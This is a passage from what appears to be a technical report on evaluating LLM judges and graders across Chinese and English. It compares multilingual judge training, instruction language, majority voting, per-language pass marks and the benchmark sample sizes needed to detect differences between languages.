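| Qwen3, no judge training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3, built on Qwen3 | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3, built on Qwen3 | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5, no judge training | 80.6% | 77.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
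| mR3, built on Qwen2.5 | 88.2% | 85.4% | 81.5% | 68.1% |
| M-Prometheus | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |

mR3 training raised Qwen3's scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points. R3's English training raised the English score but slightly lowered the other three, which suggests that the multilingual data helped mR3. However, this version of R3 was trained on only about 4,000 examples, so the comparison also reflects the amount of data.

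The smaller models help separate the effect of multilingual training from that of extra data. With 4 billion parameters, mR3 beat R3 by 2.2 points in English and 3.0 on the translations. With 8 billion, it won by 1.7 and 2.6 points. With 14 billion, it was 0.2 points behind in English and 1.1 ahead on the translations. Extra data should help in English too, so only the additional advantage on the translations, roughly one point at each size, is evidence for multilingual training. Anugraha and colleagues also tested each model after every pass through the training data and report the best result, which slightly favors their models.

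Training needed only four graphics processors, but GPT-OSS-120B first had to judge a very large pool of examples in three settings. The trained judge is also slower than a verifier that outputs a single word, because it writes out its reasoning for every answer.

### Why a multilingual model may not be a better judge

These gains can be reconciled with Fu and Liu's finding that the multilingual model Aya-Expanse was no more consistent than general-purpose models. Aya-Expanse was trained mainly to answer users in many languages, while mR3 was trained in the separate skill of applying criteria to answers.

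The two experiments also differ in that Fu and Liu measured agreement between languages, while Anugraha and colleagues measured accuracy. Training did make mR3's accuracy more even across languages. For the smallest model, the gap on M-RewardBench between the languages with the most data and the rest fell from about 1.3 points to 0.4.

Even an accurate grader can give different verdicts in the two languages. The 8-billion-parameter mR3 was wrong on 11.6% of the pairs in Simplified Chinese and 9.5% of those in English. If the pairs are the same, its choice could have differed between the languages on about 2% to 21% of them. The mR3 paper does not report the actual share, although it would be easy to calculate from parallel items.

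Training specifically for judging doesn't always work either. Pombal and colleagues trained M-Prometheus on about 480,000 examples in six languages. It did 2.3 points better than Qwen2.5 on the translations but slightly worse in English and on MM-Eval. On IndoPref, it did worse than random guessing. Within MM-Eval, it scored 95.6% on safety but only 66.2% on chat, where Qwen3, which wasn't trained for judging, scored 92.1%. Testing M-Prometheus only on safety would therefore be very misleading.

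One judge for several languages may also do worse than a separate judge for each. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues in which a judge trained jointly on six languages, none of them Chinese or English, did worse than judges trained on one language each. To test this for Chinese and English, a developer would need to train one grader on both languages and a separate one on each, with the same number of examples per language.

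A strong underlying model may make multilingual judging data less important. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained only on English preferences. It scored 88.2% on M-RewardBench, while the mR3 judge built on the same model scored 88.4%. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, scored 90.8%, higher than any version of mR3. Switching to a newer model may therefore be cheaper and more effective than training an older one to judge in more languages.

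### Chinese or English instructions

Anugraha and colleagues also directly compare instruction languages. They used GPT-4.1 to translate the instructions and criteria but left the possible verdicts in English. The table gives accuracy on the M-RewardBench pairs in Simplified Chinese. In the first two columns, the judges reasoned in English.

| Judge | English instructions | Chinese instructions | Chinese instructions and reasoning |
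|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.6% | 88.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.4% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.5% | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| mR3, 8 billion parameters | 88.4% | 88.2% | 87.6% |

Switching the instructions to Chinese changed accuracy by less than one point for five of the six judges. Language alone is therefore less likely to explain why Liu and colleagues needed Chinese prompts for *Chinese SimpleQA*, although these judges chose between two answers, while graders for *Chinese SimpleQA* match one answer to a reference.

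Making the judges reason in Chinese had a larger effect. Qwen3-14B's score fell by almost five points, but mR3's fell by less than one. Chinese is also a fairly easy case. When Qwen3-4B had to use Persian for both instructions and reasoning, its accuracy on Persian pairs fell from 81.5% to 53.3%.

Reasoning in Chinese can still be worth a small loss if Chinese-speaking reviewers need to check why the judge rejected an answer. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the reasoning that mR3 and Qwen3-14B wrote in those languages. On a scale from 1 to 3, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and Qwen3-14B averaged 2.06.

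The content of a grader's instructions may matter as much as their language. Fu and Liu asked GPT-4o to explain its grades, which increased its consistency across languages in all four of their comparisons. In the clearest case, on questions about a passage, kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.32. But the average grade moved slightly further from the right one, falling from 4.66 to 4.57 when every answer was correct and should have received a 5. Giving GPT-4o detailed criteria for each grade did not reliably help.

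### Combining several judges

Fu and Liu also combined Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B by majority vote, so an answer is judged "correct" if at least two of the three accept it. The table compares the vote's Fleiss' kappa with that of its members and of GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Lowest member | Highest member | Majority vote | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
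| MGSM (mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| WMT23 (translations) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| XDailyDialog (conversations) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| WikiLingua (summaries) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Fu and Liu compare the vote only with the judge that has the lowest kappa, which the vote beats by 0.12 to 0.25 on four of the five datasets. The vote beats the judge with the highest kappa on only two. Averaged over the datasets, the vote's kappa is 0.29, compared with 0.27 for Qwen alone. When the judges gave grades from 1 to 5, the average kappa was 0.20 for the vote and 0.21 for Qwen. Voting therefore protects a developer who might otherwise pick the worst judge, but it helps little if the developer already knows which judge is best, and it requires running three models instead of one.

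Fu and Liu do not report the vote's accuracy, and higher agreement doesn't imply higher accuracy. Voting can raise both, however. Suppose three judges mark the same answer in Chinese and English, and each verdict has an independent 80% chance of being right. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A single judge's verdicts in the two languages agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while the majority's agree 81% of the time.

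Now suppose the judges usually get a certain kind of answer wrong, for example because they don't recognize Hong Kong spellings of foreign names. If each judge is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right 10.4% of the time. Agreement between the languages still rises from 68% to 81%, as before, but this time because the majority is wrong more often than a single judge in both languages.

Real judges also make many of the same mistakes, so voting helps less. Judges from different model families should share fewer mistakes, but 15 of the 33 papers in the survey relied on a single family.

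### A pass mark for each language

Some graders score answers higher in one language than in another. Using a separate pass mark for each language corrects this if the grader adds about the same amount to the scores of right and wrong answers, but it can't restore a grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table illustrates both cases with invented scores. In each row, the scores of right and wrong answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

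| Case | Average, right answers | Average, wrong answers | Pass mark | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Chinese, all scores one point higher | 4 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| The same Chinese scores, higher pass mark | 4 | 2 | 3 | 84% | 16% |
| Chinese, only wrong answers score higher | 3 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| The same Chinese scores, higher pass mark | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 69% | 31% |

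Raising the pass mark for Chinese answers by one point fully corrects a grader that scores all of them one point too high. If the grader gives only wrong answers too high a score, a higher pass mark rejects more of them but also rejects more right answers.

A developer can set the pass mark for each language using human-marked answers in that language. A cheaper method is to choose pass marks that let the same share of answers pass in both languages, but this assumes that the Chinese and English answers are equally good. Both methods depend on identifying the language of each answer, which is unreliable for text that mixes Chinese and English.

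Some uses of a grader don't need a pass mark. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues had a model write 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They trained the first model to prefer the highest-scoring response to one whose score was about two standard deviations below the average. Raising or lowering every score in a language by the same amount does not change which two responses are chosen.

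In the main test of open-ended writing, the trained versions of two models beat the originals in all seven languages when Qwen3.6 was the judge. With a second judge, one trained model did slightly worse than its original in English and Danish. All seven languages were European, so the result may not carry over to Chinese. The method only ranks responses, whereas a safety filter has to classify a single answer as acceptable or not.

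### Human checks in each language

All these remedies need human marks to show whether they worked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* makes four recommendations:

1. Check the judge against people or established correct labels in every language in which it will be used.
2. Keep people involved, at least for a small part of the data, and report statistical uncertainty. Describe the reviewers' language skills and expertise, and allow for disagreement between them.
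3. Consider whether a simpler measure would work as well as a judge, and use established measures alongside it where possible.
4. Test for cultural and subject knowledge as well as language.

The third recommendation is easy to follow for multiple-choice exams, which a rule can often mark. The fourth matters more for open answers about Chinese law or customs, where a fluent reader without the relevant knowledge could approve a mistake. The survey also has a checklist for authors, which covers whether they used several judges and stated which languages they did and did not check. It does not specify how many answers people should mark.

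### What a Chinese-English benchmark should report

A benchmark should at least report results for each language and question type, and count right answers that the grader rejected separately from wrong answers that it accepted. It also needs a parallel subset, checked by bilingual reviewers, so that it can report a flip rate, which is how often the grader's verdict changes between the two language versions of an item. Each figure should have a confidence interval.

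For short answers, the report might look like this. The figures are invented and assume 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers in each language, plus 1,000 parallel items.

| Short answers | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 8.0% ± 1.7 | 2.0% ± 0.9 |
| Wrong answers wrongly accepted | 4.0% ± 1.2 | 2.0% ± 0.9 |
| Flip rate on parallel items | 7.0% ± 1.6 | (same items) |

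A developer could see from this table that the grader's main fault is rejecting correct answers in Chinese, which a pooled accuracy of 96% would not show.

The number of items determines how small a difference the benchmark can detect. Suppose a grader is 95% accurate in English and 92% accurate in Chinese, and the items in the two languages are unrelated. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each language is

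n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. None of the four question types in VAR's test set has that many Chinese items. The number of items needed also grows as accuracy falls, reaching about 2,600 per language for a grader that scores 83% in one language and 80% in the other.

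Parallel items reduce the number needed because each item is compared with its counterpart in the other language. If the verdict changes between languages on 7% of them, about 610 items in each language are enough to detect the same three-point difference. A benchmark with several responses to each question needs more items.

To detect a rise from 5% to 8% in wrongly rejected answers, a benchmark of unrelated items needs about 1,055 right answers in each language, plus as many wrong answers to detect the same rise in wrongly accepted ones. With four question types, that comes to more than 8,000 human-marked answers per language. A team that can't mark that many could aim to detect only a five-point difference, from 95% to 90%, which takes about 430 answers per language for each rate and question type.
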